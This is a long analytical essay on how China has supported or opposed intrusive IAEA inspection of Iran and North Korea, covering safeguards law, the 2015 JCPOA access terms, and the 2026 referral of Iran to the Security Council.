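# China's support for intrusive inspection of Iran and North Korea

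## Nuclear inspection and the two cases in outline

Nuclear inspection means checking inside a state that it is not using its uranium or plutonium for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of this work under agreements with each state. China has been involved in two of the hardest cases, Iran and North Korea. It was one of the six powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and it endorsed the deal's far-reaching inspection terms. From 2003 to 2008 it chaired the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's weapons programme, whose other members were the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia, and it drafted rules for verifying what North Korea claimed to possess.

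On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran had kept inspectors out of its main nuclear sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, and China voted against it with Russia and Niger, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. China's representative said the root cause of the breakdown was two rounds of strikes on facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which China, Russia and Iran said the referral "lacks a legal basis".

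China accepted intrusive inspection of Iran in 2015 but in 2026 opposed reporting Iran for refusing inspectors. Inspection is intrusive when it goes beyond what the state has itself declared, through short-notice visits, access to undeclared sites, sampling, interviews or continuous monitoring. China's two positions need not contradict each other, because a government can approve of an inspection and still object to a particular response when it is refused. Judging whether China's record is consistent requires knowing which inspections a state has already agreed to, which it may lawfully refuse, and who decides what follows a refusal.

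### What inspectors may do and what a state may refuse

Suppose a workshop in an industrial district looks like a metal shop from the street. The IAEA suspects that technicians there once fed uranium gas through a few centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and that the state never declared it.

Every state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. These agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state reports what material it holds and where, and inspectors check those reports against the material itself. They may read records, make their own measurements, obtain duplicate samples at agreed measuring points and, where the state has consented, attach seals. They must give at least 24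 hours' notice of routine visits to larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week's notice for most other facilities, though they may make some visits unannounced.

Even the amount of inspection is capped. The annual maximum at those larger plants is 30 × √E person-days, where E is the stock or the annual throughput, whichever is greater, in a weighted unit called the effective kilogram. For a plant with 400 effective kilograms, the maximum is 600 person-days.

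The state keeps several protections. It may reject an individual inspector, although the Board can take up repeated rejections that obstruct inspections. It may send officials to accompany inspectors and keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises. The most important protection for the workshop is that routine inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have listed beforehand. Because the workshop is not listed, a routine inspector has no right to enter it and could at best notice that a declared plant's nuclear material accounts don't balance.

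Iran's present refusal belongs to this lowest level. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* has been in force since 15 May 1974, and the bombed enrichment plants are declared facilities under it. Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 under a law of its parliament, citing the attacks, the IAEA's failure to condemn them and safety, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reported. The IAEA template does foresee such trouble: where unusual circumstances call for long limits on access, the state and the agency must promptly arrange some other way for the agency to do its job. But Iran has also withheld updated reports on its material, the Arms Control Association notes, and a wrecked building is a poor reason for withholding a written account. (One could answer on Iran's behalf that such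 an account doubles as a target list while the threat of strikes lasts. That is a serious point, though it argues for guarding the information closely and not for ending the reports.)

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) recounts how inspections under the older system, which were designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Outsiders discovered the weapons programmes behind these facilities, or the states gave them up, before any produced a weapon, but Iraq came close. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, meant to give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state chooses whether to conclude one, but is bound by it once it is in force. By the IAEA's count, 141 states had one in force on 31 March 2023.

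Under an Additional Protocol the state declares much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and similar equipment, research that involves no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors also gain what the agency calls complementary access, and the terms depend heavily on where the workshop is. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) reproduces the relevant articles. If the workshop is inside a declared nuclear site, inspectors already there can ask to see it at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. They may look around, take samples and use radiation detectors straight away.

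If the location is outside a declared nuclear site, inspectors must normally give 24 hours' written notice with reasons. They must also first give the state a chance to clear the matter up, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. At first, they may only take environmental samples. If the samples don't resolve the question, they may also look around and use radiation detectors, but anything further needs the state's agreement.

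The state has some room to resist. It may escort the inspectors and insist on "managed access", for example by shrouding commercial equipment or fixing a route through the building, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. It may also say that it cannot provide access to the workshop across town. It must then make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means, a phrase that leaves a determined government a lot of latitude. The agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and it may not sample whole regions until the Board has approved the technique.

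Special inspections are an older power under the basic safeguards agreement, so the IAEA can request one in a state that has no Additional Protocol. It can do so if it judges that the state's information and explanations, together with the results of routine inspections, are not adequate for it to do its job. It could then seek access to the workshop and its papers without having to take samples first. However, the IAEA's template agreement provides for this extra access "in agreement with the State". A state that disagrees can take the question to the Board or to arbitrators. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act at once, whatever stage the arbitration has reached. The state can still refuse entry, but it would then be defying the Board.

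According to the IAEA guidance, special inspections "have not often been carried out". A likely reason is that by requesting one, the agency announces that it does not believe the state. Baker observes that the political bar to visiting a suspect site is much lower under an Additional Protocol, which probably explains why inspectors use that power instead, even though it looks weaker.

A country can also accept further measures that apply only to itself, usually in exchange for something. Negotiators can name a specific site, station monitors there, or set a deadline for opening it to inspectors. The 2015 Iran deal, for example, put a time limit on disputes over access. The state may refuse anything it did not agree to. Such terms can also fall short of the general rules. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and since then its negotiating partners have had to bargain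 for powers that are routine elsewhere. In 2008 the Six-Party Talks stalled over whether inspectors could take samples.

### What a sample can show

Environmental sampling is a simple procedure, but it can cause a diplomatic breakdown. An inspector wipes a cloth over a bench or a ventilation duct, or collects soil or water, and a laboratory checks the sample for particles of nuclear material. Work with uranium or plutonium sheds particles too small to see, which lodge in cracks and remain even after a lot of scrubbing.

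Particles of uranium and plutonium matter to inspectors because they can show how the material was processed. In natural uranium, about 0.7 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, which a laboratory can measure in a single particle. Suppose a state has declared that it never enriched uranium beyond 3.67 per cent, the limit in the 2015 deal, and a particle from one of its workshops measures 20 per cent. Either the declaration is false or the particle came from somewhere else. With plutonium, the mix of isotopes and decay products helps to show when it was separated from spent fuel. This can contradict a state's account of how often it ran its reprocessing plant, and therefore of how much plutonium it separated.

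Second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country, so a positive sample requires the state to explain it but does not prove a violation. A clean sample proves little if the owners have had months to strip the room, which is why the length of notice matters so much. In Iran the agency found uranium traces at undeclared sites and spent years asking about them. On 12 June 2025, the day before the Israeli bombing began, the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain the traces, The Straits Times reported.

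### From the inspector to the Security Council

Inspectors cannot punish a state. If samples from a workshop look suspicious, the agency asks the state to explain. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Director General (Rafael Grossi in 2026) reports to the Board of Governors. The Board can demand that the state act. It can also report the state to the Security Council (called "referral") if it concludes that inspectors cannot confirm that all the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons.

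That threshold in the IAEA template is low, since the Board need not find a weapons programme or even that material is missing. It must, however, allow the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. In November 2026 the agency used almost the template's words to report that it could not rule out diversion in Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

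The finding and the referral can be separate decisions. For Iran, the finding came in June 2025 and the referral in September 2026. China has one of the Board's 35 votes and no veto, so its opposition in September did not affect the outcome.

China is one of the five permanent members of the Security Council, any of which can veto a binding demand or a sanction. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear work and cooperate with the agency, then imposed sanctions when it did not, according to the Arms Control Association. Few expect the Council to do this again. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the 2026 referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), since China and Russia would probably block pressure in the Council.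 The veto did not prevent the old sanctions from returning in 2025, because the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal contained a "snapback" procedure for restoring them without a new vote that anyone could veto.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors on 19 November, despite the referral, and that the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran at the Board that day and accused it of "stonewalling".

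### The two classes of state

China does not bear these duties in the way Iran does. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) lists the five that qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty requires "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party" to accept safeguards, in language that the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* reproduces. Because the cutoff date is fixed, North Korea could not become exempt by testing a nuclear device.

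Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to the asymmetry in 1967, before the treaty existed. *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, traces Washington's later decision to accept some safeguards at home to that dispute. The treaty's other four nuclear-weapon states, including China, have also voluntarily admitted inspectors to some civilian facilities. The same five states hold the vetoes in the Security Council. China therefore helps decide what happens to states that refuse inspections, although it has no treaty duty to undergo such inspections itself.

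### Chronology

- **15 May 1974:** Iran's safeguards agreement enters into force.
- **April 1993:** The Board reports North Korea to the Security Council after it refuses a special inspection.
- **January 2003:** North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT.
- **August 2003:** The Six-Party Talks open in Beijing.
- **February 2006:** The Board reports Iran to the Security Council.
- **October 2006:** North Korea tests a nuclear device for the first time.
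- **December 2008:** The last round of the Six-Party Talks ends without agreement on verification.
- **July 2015:** Iran, six powers and the European Union conclude the JCPOA.
- **June 2025:** The Board finds Iran in non-compliance; Israel and the United States bomb its nuclear sites; Iran suspends cooperation with the IAEA.
- **September 2025:** UN sanctions on Iran return through snapback.
- **28 February 2026:** A second war begins, with further strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities.
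- **9 September 2026:** The Board again reports Iran to the Security Council; China votes against.

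## Four explanations of China's record

At least four views could explain why China endorsed the inspection terms of 2015 and opposed the referral of 2026. The legal-principle view, which the Chinese government holds, is that China backs inspection when it rests on a treaty, the competent international body carries it out, and the inspected state consents. The self-exemption view is that China backs intrusive inspection of other states but resists it for itself. The alignment view is that China's support varies with its relations with the inspected state and with Washington. The enforcement-limits view is that China agrees to inspection terms but opposes the penalties that would make a refusing state comply.

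The labels are only for convenience. Most people who hold these views were writing about one country or one dispute, and a person can hold more than one of them.

### Inspection under law

China's Foreign Ministry's report to the NPT's 2026 review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), supported more effective IAEA safeguards, provided that they are "premised on impartiality and objectivity". That condition is uncontroversial in Vienna. At the Board meeting that reported Iran, the United States, Britain, France and Germany praised the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work" in a joint statement, which the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

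The two sides disagree about who has been partial. Shen (2026), in *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, accused "a small number of countries" of double standards that erode confidence in the NPT and in safeguards. China's main example is AUKUS, the agreement under which the United States and Britain are to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. In its November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the State Council Information Office complains that this would be the first transfer of naval reactors and weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-weapon states to a state without nuclear weapons. China wants the IAEA's members to discuss the safeguards for those submarines thoroughly and to decide by consensus.

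The white paper is also China's fullest recent statement on verification in general, and it is mostly favourable. The government wants the states with the largest nuclear arsenals to reduce them in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally-binding manner". It supports an "internationally verifiable" treaty against producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. It wants the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, to gain a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". It supports investigating alleged chemical attacks under the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures and opposes attempts to bypass them. The passages on outer space and military uses of AI also call for international rules but do not mention verification.

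The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that all three of China's arms control white papers emphasize multilateralism centered on the United Nations, which suggests that China did not invent these positions for the dispute over Iran.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated the underlying principle most plainly in *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025): verification of nuclear disarmament must be part of a specific treaty, and no one should seek a single template for all cases. The ministry was writing about dismantling warheads, but applied to Iran, the principle would mean that inspectors may do whatever Iran's own agreements allow, and may not do more just because other governments distrust Iran.

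Li Song, China's ambassador to the IAEA, spoke in favour of inspecting Iran before and after it was bombed. Three months before Israel's first strikes, he urged other governments to back the agency in "maintaining and strengthening safeguards cooperation with Iran" (Li, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song on Verification and monitoring*). That November, he welcomed inspections at the plants that the strikes had not hit (Li, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)*). In June 2026, he asked for verification to proceed "smoothly and effectively", free from political obstacles and threats of force (Li, 2026, *H.E. Ambassador Li Song's Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*). China would have little reason to make these statements if it simply wanted inspectors out of Iran.

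If the legal-principle view is right, China should support access wherever a state is clearly obliged to give it, whichever state that is. One of China's general positions fits this view. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called on all states outside the NPT to join as non-nuclear-weapon states and put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Those states include Pakistan, a close partner of China, as well as India and Israel. But none of the three is likely to comply, so China risks little by making the call.

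The view is hard to test because "consent" could mean two things. Iran consented to inspection when it concluded its safeguards agreement in the 1970s, and such an agreement would achieve little if every visit needed fresh consent. If China means that original consent, its principle commits it to backing the inspectors when Iran shuts them out. But if China means consent to each visit, the principle is compatible with any refusal by Iran, and therefore with any vote by China.

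In September 2026 China leaned towards the looser reading. Its joint statement with Iran and Russia, which appears as Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), calls guarantees against further attacks "indispensable" for the further development of Iran's cooperation. A state that has just suffered two rounds of bombing has every reason to want such guarantees, but the standard safeguards agreement does not make inspection conditional on them. The three governments also assert that the referral lacks a legal basis without naming the provision it breaches. (They are more specific about sanctions: they argue that the Council resolution behind the 2015 deal expired on 18 October 2025 and that the European attempt to restore sanctions under it was void.)

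Their complaint about fairness is stronger. The draft resolution did not explicitly mention the attacks, although the United States, one of its sponsors, had taken part in them. Chinese specialists had doubted American motives long before. *Chinese Perspectives on the Iran Nuclear Issue*, from Peking University's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding, includes a 2019 article in which Yu Hongyang, a former ambassador to Tehran, and three co-authors argued that Washington was using the nuclear issue as an "excuse" to contain Iran, and that the remedy lay in international law and "equal dialogues". This gives an honest legalist a reason to vote against a particular resolution, but not against every resolution regardless of how fairly it is drafted.

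### Inspection for others

China's critics point to its secrecy about its own arsenal. *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Ashtakala, 2026), an article about nuclear testing, comes closest to a full argument for the self-exemption view. Ashtakala argues that China echoes the disarmament language of the Non-Aligned Movement, a coalition of developing countries, to make it hard for other governments to challenge its record without appearing to oppose disarmament. China supports the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, and the treaty's monitoring system, but it has "restricted the flow of data" from stations on its own territory to the organisation that runs the system.

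US officials suspect that China has tested small nuclear devices at Lop Nur, its old test site. On 22 June 2020 the monitoring system detected two very small seismic events there. The organisation that runs it could not confidently determine their cause because they fell below the system's detection threshold, equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT. China calls the accusation an outright lie, and Ashtakala accepts that the public evidence is inconclusive. The complaint holds whether or not China tested, because if China has nothing to hide, it could help its own case by sharing the data, and it asks other states to reassure the world in much this way.

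American officials make the same criticism. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* quotes a 2020 State Department report that cited extensive excavation at Lop Nur and a "lack of transparency" about testing there. Arms Control Today's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* reports the Pentagon's assessment that Beijing shows "no appetite" for arms control talks.

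The white paper also gives critics something to quote. States should practise nuclear transparency "voluntarily in accordance with their national conditions", and at present transparency about intentions and policies matters most. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first therefore counts, in the government's view, as the "most practical measure of transparency". But an inspector can't check an intention. For Security Outlines' *Moralising Arms Control Vocabulary*, the document's moral language justifies unequal obligations and displaces verification and enforcement. That goes a little far, since the verification protocol that China wants for biological weapons would bind China too. (Then again, it is easy to advocate a protocol that does not yet exist.)

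The secrecy has a military reason. A country with a small arsenal has to worry that an enemy who knew where its missiles were could destroy them first. The University of Technology Sydney (2025), drawing on the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, traces China's arms control diplomacy to its position as the weaker party in nuclear relationships since 1964. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* says an old suspicion that others use arms control to trick or restrict China also still shapes its policy. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thought greater openness about the arsenal "was never likely".

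This evidence shows that China is secretive about its nuclear weapons, but it doesn't establish the self-exemption view, because the NPT itself exempts China from the safeguards it requires of Iran. Even withholding the data may not breach a binding duty, since the test-ban treaty is not in force and China has signed but not ratified it. The self-exemption view adds something only if the gap between what China asks of others and what it accepts itself is wider than their different legal obligations can explain.

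The best place to look for that gap is a treaty that gives China the same duties as every other member, and the Chemical Weapons Convention comes close. In a position paper published by the OPCW (2023), the convention's inspectorate, China asked for industrial verification in a "full, effective, and non-discriminatory manner" and said it had received more of the inspectorate's visits than any other state. If that count is accurate, it is evidence against the view that China resists foreign inspectors on principle.

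China's votes against resolutions on Iran are also hard to explain under the self-exemption view, because a state that wanted inspectors everywhere except at home would have no reason to cast them. China could plausibly fear a precedent, since the Board might one day use against China a power it uses against Iran today. But a government with that fear would also resist intrusive rules for other states, which conflicts with the self-exemption view that China supports such rules.

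### Friends and rivals

When Xi Jinping visited North Korea in 2019, he spoke of China's support for efforts to denuclearize the Korean peninsula. On his next visit, in 2026, he did not mention the subject in public. A month before that visit, after a summit in Beijing, the White House had announced that Xi and Donald Trump shared the goal of denuclearizing North Korea, but Beijing did not publicly repeat the claim.

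Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks Beijing has made a major policy change and chosen to "tacitly accept the reality of a nuclear North Korea". He said in WKYU's *China re‑centers North Korea ties as nuclear silence reshapes balance* that Beijing plays down the weapons to improve relations with Pyongyang. The Korea Herald quoted Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute as saying, "China is more focused on denying US influence than denying North Korea nuclear weapons." Ellen Kim of the Korea Economic Institute of America dates China's ambiguity to 2024 and thinks China has avoided provoking North Korea partly because it fears losing influence there to Moscow.

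China's silence is more significant because it carries risks for China. A nuclear North Korea gives South Korea and Japan a reason to seek their own nuclear weapons, and Beijing used to support denuclearization openly because it feared they would. Zhao adds that China's new approach could push both countries closer to the United States. If he and Cronin are right, China is accepting a security risk for the sake of its relationship with North Korea.

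Jon Alterman made a similar argument about Iran in *China Headaches for Iran Deal* (2021), a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At the time, China accounted for about a third of Iran's trade, while Iran accounted for less than 1 per cent of China's. Alterman wrote that China would rather Iran did not get the bomb, but does not feel threatened by it. China therefore treats Iran as a "useful instrument", moving closer to Tehran or further away partly to adjust its distance from Washington. In 2021 it mainly wanted to move away from Washington.

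If the alignment view is right, China's votes should change when relations change, even if obligations do not. Iran is a good test because its basic safeguards agreement has been in force throughout. China allowed UN sanctions on Iran after 2006 but opposed their return in 2025, which fits this view. A defender of the legal-principle view would reply that more than China's relations had changed, since the United States abandoned the nuclear deal in 2018 and bombed Iran in 2025. The legal explanation would be harder to defend if China's position shifted after its relations with the United States worsened but before the United States abandoned the deal.

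The Korean evidence is also limited, because staying silent at a summit is not the same as voting against inspection, and a guest may avoid embarrassing his host without changing his policy. China's relations with a target state and with Washington can also give it reasons to vote in opposite ways, so an analyst can always explain a vote afterward by choosing the relationship that fits. The 2026 visit offers modest evidence that Pyongyang mattered more to China than any improvement with Washington, since Xi stayed silent so soon after meeting Trump. Cronin could reply that one summit doesn't end a rivalry.

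### Terms without penalties

Chinese diplomats are most emphatic about pressure. Xinhua's *China opposes E3 'snapback' move against Iran, calls for greater diplomatic efforts* (2025) reports that China "explicitly opposes" the move by France, Britain and Germany to restore UN sanctions on Iran. After the second round of strikes, Li told the Board in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song Under the Agenda Item 5(d)* (2026) that neither force nor "sanctions-based pressure" could fundamentally resolve such problems. By June, as the Board moved towards a referral, Li said that the Security Council "offers no way out".

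The preference comes with an argument that pressure costs inspectors access they have or are about to regain. Israel's first strikes came a day after the Board's finding against Iran in June 2025, and Iran then shut inspectors out. In September 2025 the IAEA's Director General and Iran agreed in Cairo to restore inspections. According to Li, this should have been the chance to restore them in full, but the three European governments seriously undermined the progress by forcing the return of sanctions.

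The Cairo agreement supports the argument better than the events of June do, because a penalty was imposed after the agreement was reached but before it was carried out. The events of June mainly show that bombing stops inspections, which a supporter of referrals can accept. Dialogue had not been working well before June either, since Iran had still not explained the uranium traces. Still, a government could sincerely believe that penalties make inspection less likely, and so accept very intrusive terms while opposing almost every attempt to punish a breach of them.

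Less flattering motives would produce the same behaviour. In the CSIS commentary, Alterman described the conventional wisdom that China avoided a prominent role in the Iran talks, let Russia do "the hard negotiating and the threatening", and voted for whatever Russia supported. He called China a "free rider" on other countries' efforts to restrain Iran. A free rider will readily sign an inspection agreement because others will enforce it, but has less reason to support sanctions that would cut off its discounted oil.

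Alterman himself thought the pattern was starting to change by 2021. China's imports of Iranian oil, in defiance of US sanctions, had reached about a million barrels a day that May, and China was absent from the collective effort to bring Iran back into compliance, while Russia was heavily involved. In any case, following Russia is different from objecting to penalties. If China merely follows Russia, it will vote for sanctions whenever Russia does. If it objects to penalties, it should resist them, or at least try to weaken them, even when Russia agrees.

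If the enforcement-limits view is right, China should agree to inspection texts and oppose penalties, for partners and rivals alike. It should also be willing to vote for a resolution that calls for access to a state and contains no threat, so its vote on such a resolution would test the view. China's defenders could say that even a mild resolution is the first step towards punishment, and the path from the June 2025 finding to the September 2026 referral gives them some support. But this reply counts any formal criticism as a penalty, and on that definition China's support for inspection would have very little practical effect.

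China's objection may also be narrower than its diplomats make it sound. In the white paper, the government opposes "the use of force or illegal sanctions" against Iran. The word "illegal" leaves room for sanctions that the Security Council properly adopts, and the government also claims to strictly implement the Council's non-proliferation resolutions.

### Where the explanations part

These explanations are largely compatible. China can believe in treaty-based inspection and doubt that sanctions will produce it; Li said both in one speech. It can also rely on its NPT exemption at home and favour its partners abroad. Alignment might even determine when China acts on its dislike of penalties, if it tolerates sanctions on a state it cares little about but resists them for a partner.

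The legal-principle and alignment views conflict, because China cannot apply the same rule to every target and also favor its friends. The legal-principle and enforcement-limits views conflict more narrowly, over referrals to the Security Council. The IAEA's rules provide for such referrals, so a government that opposes every one is opposing part of the law it invokes. A few simplified cases show how China would be expected to act if each view were right on its own.

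| Case | Legal-principle | Self-exemption | Alignment | Enforcement-limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner refuses inspections required by treaty; a fair resolution only asks for access | Support | Support | Oppose or abstain | Support |
| The same, with a lawful penalty | Support | Unclear | Oppose | Oppose |
| A rival refuses inspections required by treaty; the resolution carries a lawful penalty | Support | Unclear | Support | Oppose |
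| A treaty with equal duties for all requires inspections in China | Accept | Resist | Unclear | Accept |

In practice, a vote to protect a partner often looks the same as a vote against sanctions, because Iran and North Korea have both been China's partners to some degree and both have faced the threat of penalties. Which explanation fits best depends largely on the answers to the following questions.

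China may have accepted the intrusive terms only nominally. It endorsed the inspections in the 2015 deal, but Iran had agreed to them too, so China did not have to choose between the inspectors and Iran. If Russia and the Western powers did the hard bargaining, China may just have signed what they wrote. The rules that China itself drafted in the Six-Party Talks are better evidence of what it wanted. If its acceptance was only nominal, the legal-principle and enforcement-limits views both fail, because both depend on that acceptance being real.

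Supporting an inspection that the host welcomes is easy, so the test of China's support is whether it continues when the host refuses. Since June 2025 Iran's refusal has been linked to the bombing of its plants, which gives China a respectable reason to side with it. Cases without that excuse provide clearer evidence, such as Iran before the strikes, or North Korea in 1993, when it refused a special inspection without having been attacked.

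China's support for inspection may depend on whether the target is China itself, whether the target is a partner or a US ally, or whether a penalty is attached. China asks for more scrutiny of US allies, including Australia over its submarines and Japan over the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. It wants stronger international verification of Japan's work to destroy those weapons. This demand fits the alignment view but is weak evidence for it, because the weapons have injured or killed more than 2,000 people since the war, by China's count, and a government of any alignment would want them found. China's treatment of its own partners is better evidence. A vote against a fair, penalty-free request for access that a partner's treaty requires would count heavily against both the legal-principle and the enforcement-limits views. A vote for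 lawful sanctions on a partner would count just as heavily against the alignment view.

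## The inspection terms China accepted in the 2015 Iran deal

China may have joined the JCPOA of 14 July 2015 because it wanted intrusive inspection of Iran, or it may have accepted the inspectors only to end sanctions on a trading partner or a crisis that could have led to an Israeli attack. Judging its motive requires knowing how far the inspection terms went, whether China worked for them, and whether it kept any means of stopping them.

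The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorses the deal and reprints it in full. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 20 July, so China accepted the terms first in the negotiations and again in this vote.

### What Iran had to open

Some of the terms were ones that many countries accept. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally, without waiting for parliament to ratify it. The government was to seek ratification within eight years, though the decision stayed with parliament. Iran also accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one.

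The terms special to Iran went much further. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so the negotiators arranged for inspectors to monitor both before they reached any plant. The IAEA could track all uranium ore concentrate, the powder that a mill makes from ore, as far as the conversion plant at Isfahan, whether Iran had produced or bought it. The agency could also count, number and keep under surveillance every centrifuge rotor tube and every bellows, a flexible part of the rotor. Iran had to declare the machines that make these parts and let the agency monitor them continuously. To run a secret enrichment plant, Iran would first have needed an undeclared source of ore and an undeclared rotor factory.

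Inspectors could ask for daily access to the relevant buildings at two declared sites: Natanz, the main enrichment site, and Fordow, where Iran had agreed to stop enriching. Instruments could measure enrichment levels during operation and send the readings automatically to an on-site IAEA office. Iran was to admit between 130 and 150 designated inspectors, generally from countries that had diplomatic relations with it, which excluded Americans.

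| Term | How long it was to last |
|---|---|
| Tracking of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Inventory and surveillance of rotors and bellows | 20 years |
| Online enrichment measurement and electronic seals | 15 years or longer |
| Daily access on request at Natanz and Fordow | 15 years |
| Time limits on disputes over access to undeclared places | 15 years |
| Early notice of new nuclear plants | As long as Iran's safeguards agreement |
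| Ban on certain weapons-related research | No end date |

The research ban covers computer models of nuclear explosions, explosively driven neutron sources and, unless the deal's members approve a non-nuclear use, certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, but much of this work needs no uranium or plutonium. In that sense the ban was the most ambitious term in the deal, but it was also the hardest to check because the negotiators attached no routine inspection to it. Inspectors who suspected such work at an undeclared place would have had to use the procedure for disputed access, which extends to any "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA".

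China committed to less than the long durations suggest. Most of them run from 16 January 2016, so on paper the ore monitoring lasts until 2041. But the Security Council asked the IAEA to carry out the monitoring in a resolution that was due to expire after ten years, unless the old sanctions had returned by then. China holds that the resolution did expire. *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (Iran Watch, 2026), a joint statement by China, Iran and Russia, calls the Board's agenda item on the subject "not relevant".

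China also accepted these terms for Iran alone. Under the resolution, nothing in the deal sets a precedent for any other state, for the principles of international law or for anyone's duties under the NPT, and the deal itself contains the same reservation. Several governments had reason to want that clause, certainly including China. Because of it, nobody can cite China's consent to rotor counting in Iran as consent to it anywhere else.

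### Twenty-four days

Suppose that the suspicious workshop described earlier stands in an Iranian city and that Iran has never declared it. Under the Additional Protocol alone, an argument over whether inspectors could enter might run on for months. The JCPOA left the Protocol's powers as they were and added a timetable for such arguments:

1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation. This step has no deadline.
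2. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, it requests access in writing and gives its reasons. The clock starts here. Iran may propose another way to settle the matter, which the agency should consider promptly.
3. Iran and the agency have 14 days from the request to reach a satisfactory arrangement.
4. If they fail, the dispute goes to the Joint Commission, the body in which the parties to the deal supervised it. Its members have up to seven days to consult and to advise on the "necessary means" of resolving the agency's concern.
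5. Iran then has three days to carry out those means.

The total is 14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days. The period could be longer in practice, because the agency might first accept an alternative from Iran and later find that this had settled nothing. The Commission could also choose a means other than a visit. The agency had to keep its requests to the minimum necessary and could not aim them at interfering with Iran's military activities, although the text exempts no military site.

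Critics can fairly say that a lot can be removed from a workshop in 24 days. The delay matters less where someone has handled uranium, because uranium leaves traces, but computers and cameras can easily be removed. The timetable was therefore weakest for the weapons-related research that inspectors had no other way of reaching.

The fourth step is the important one for judging China. The Commission had eight members: Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The deal's *Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives each member one vote and normally requires consensus, except in disputes over access, where five votes are enough. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could therefore together require Iran to satisfy the inspectors, even if China, Russia and Iran all voted no.

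Under the deal's voting rule, China could not block access to a site, even with Russia and Iran, if the Commission's five Western members all voted for it. If one of the five, such as Britain or the EU, had not voted yes, the others would have needed China's or Russia's vote. China could still block other decisions, because the Commission needed consensus to approve the final design of the Arak reactor, to let Iran build prototypes of new centrifuges, and to resolve complaints about the lifting of sanctions. If China's negotiators had set out to protect Iran from unwelcome visits, they would have insisted on consensus for access too.

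After the United States withdrew in May 2018, four of the seven remaining members were Western, but the text still required five votes. Unless Iran voted for an inspection it was resisting, the Western members needed China or Russia to join them, so China and Russia together could block any request. If the text had required a majority instead of five votes, the four Western members could still have carried a vote on their own.

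### A veto that could only restore sanctions

The Joint Commission could not impose penalties itself. If Iran ignored it, the other parties could trigger snapback, under which the Security Council would vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted rather than whether to reimpose them.

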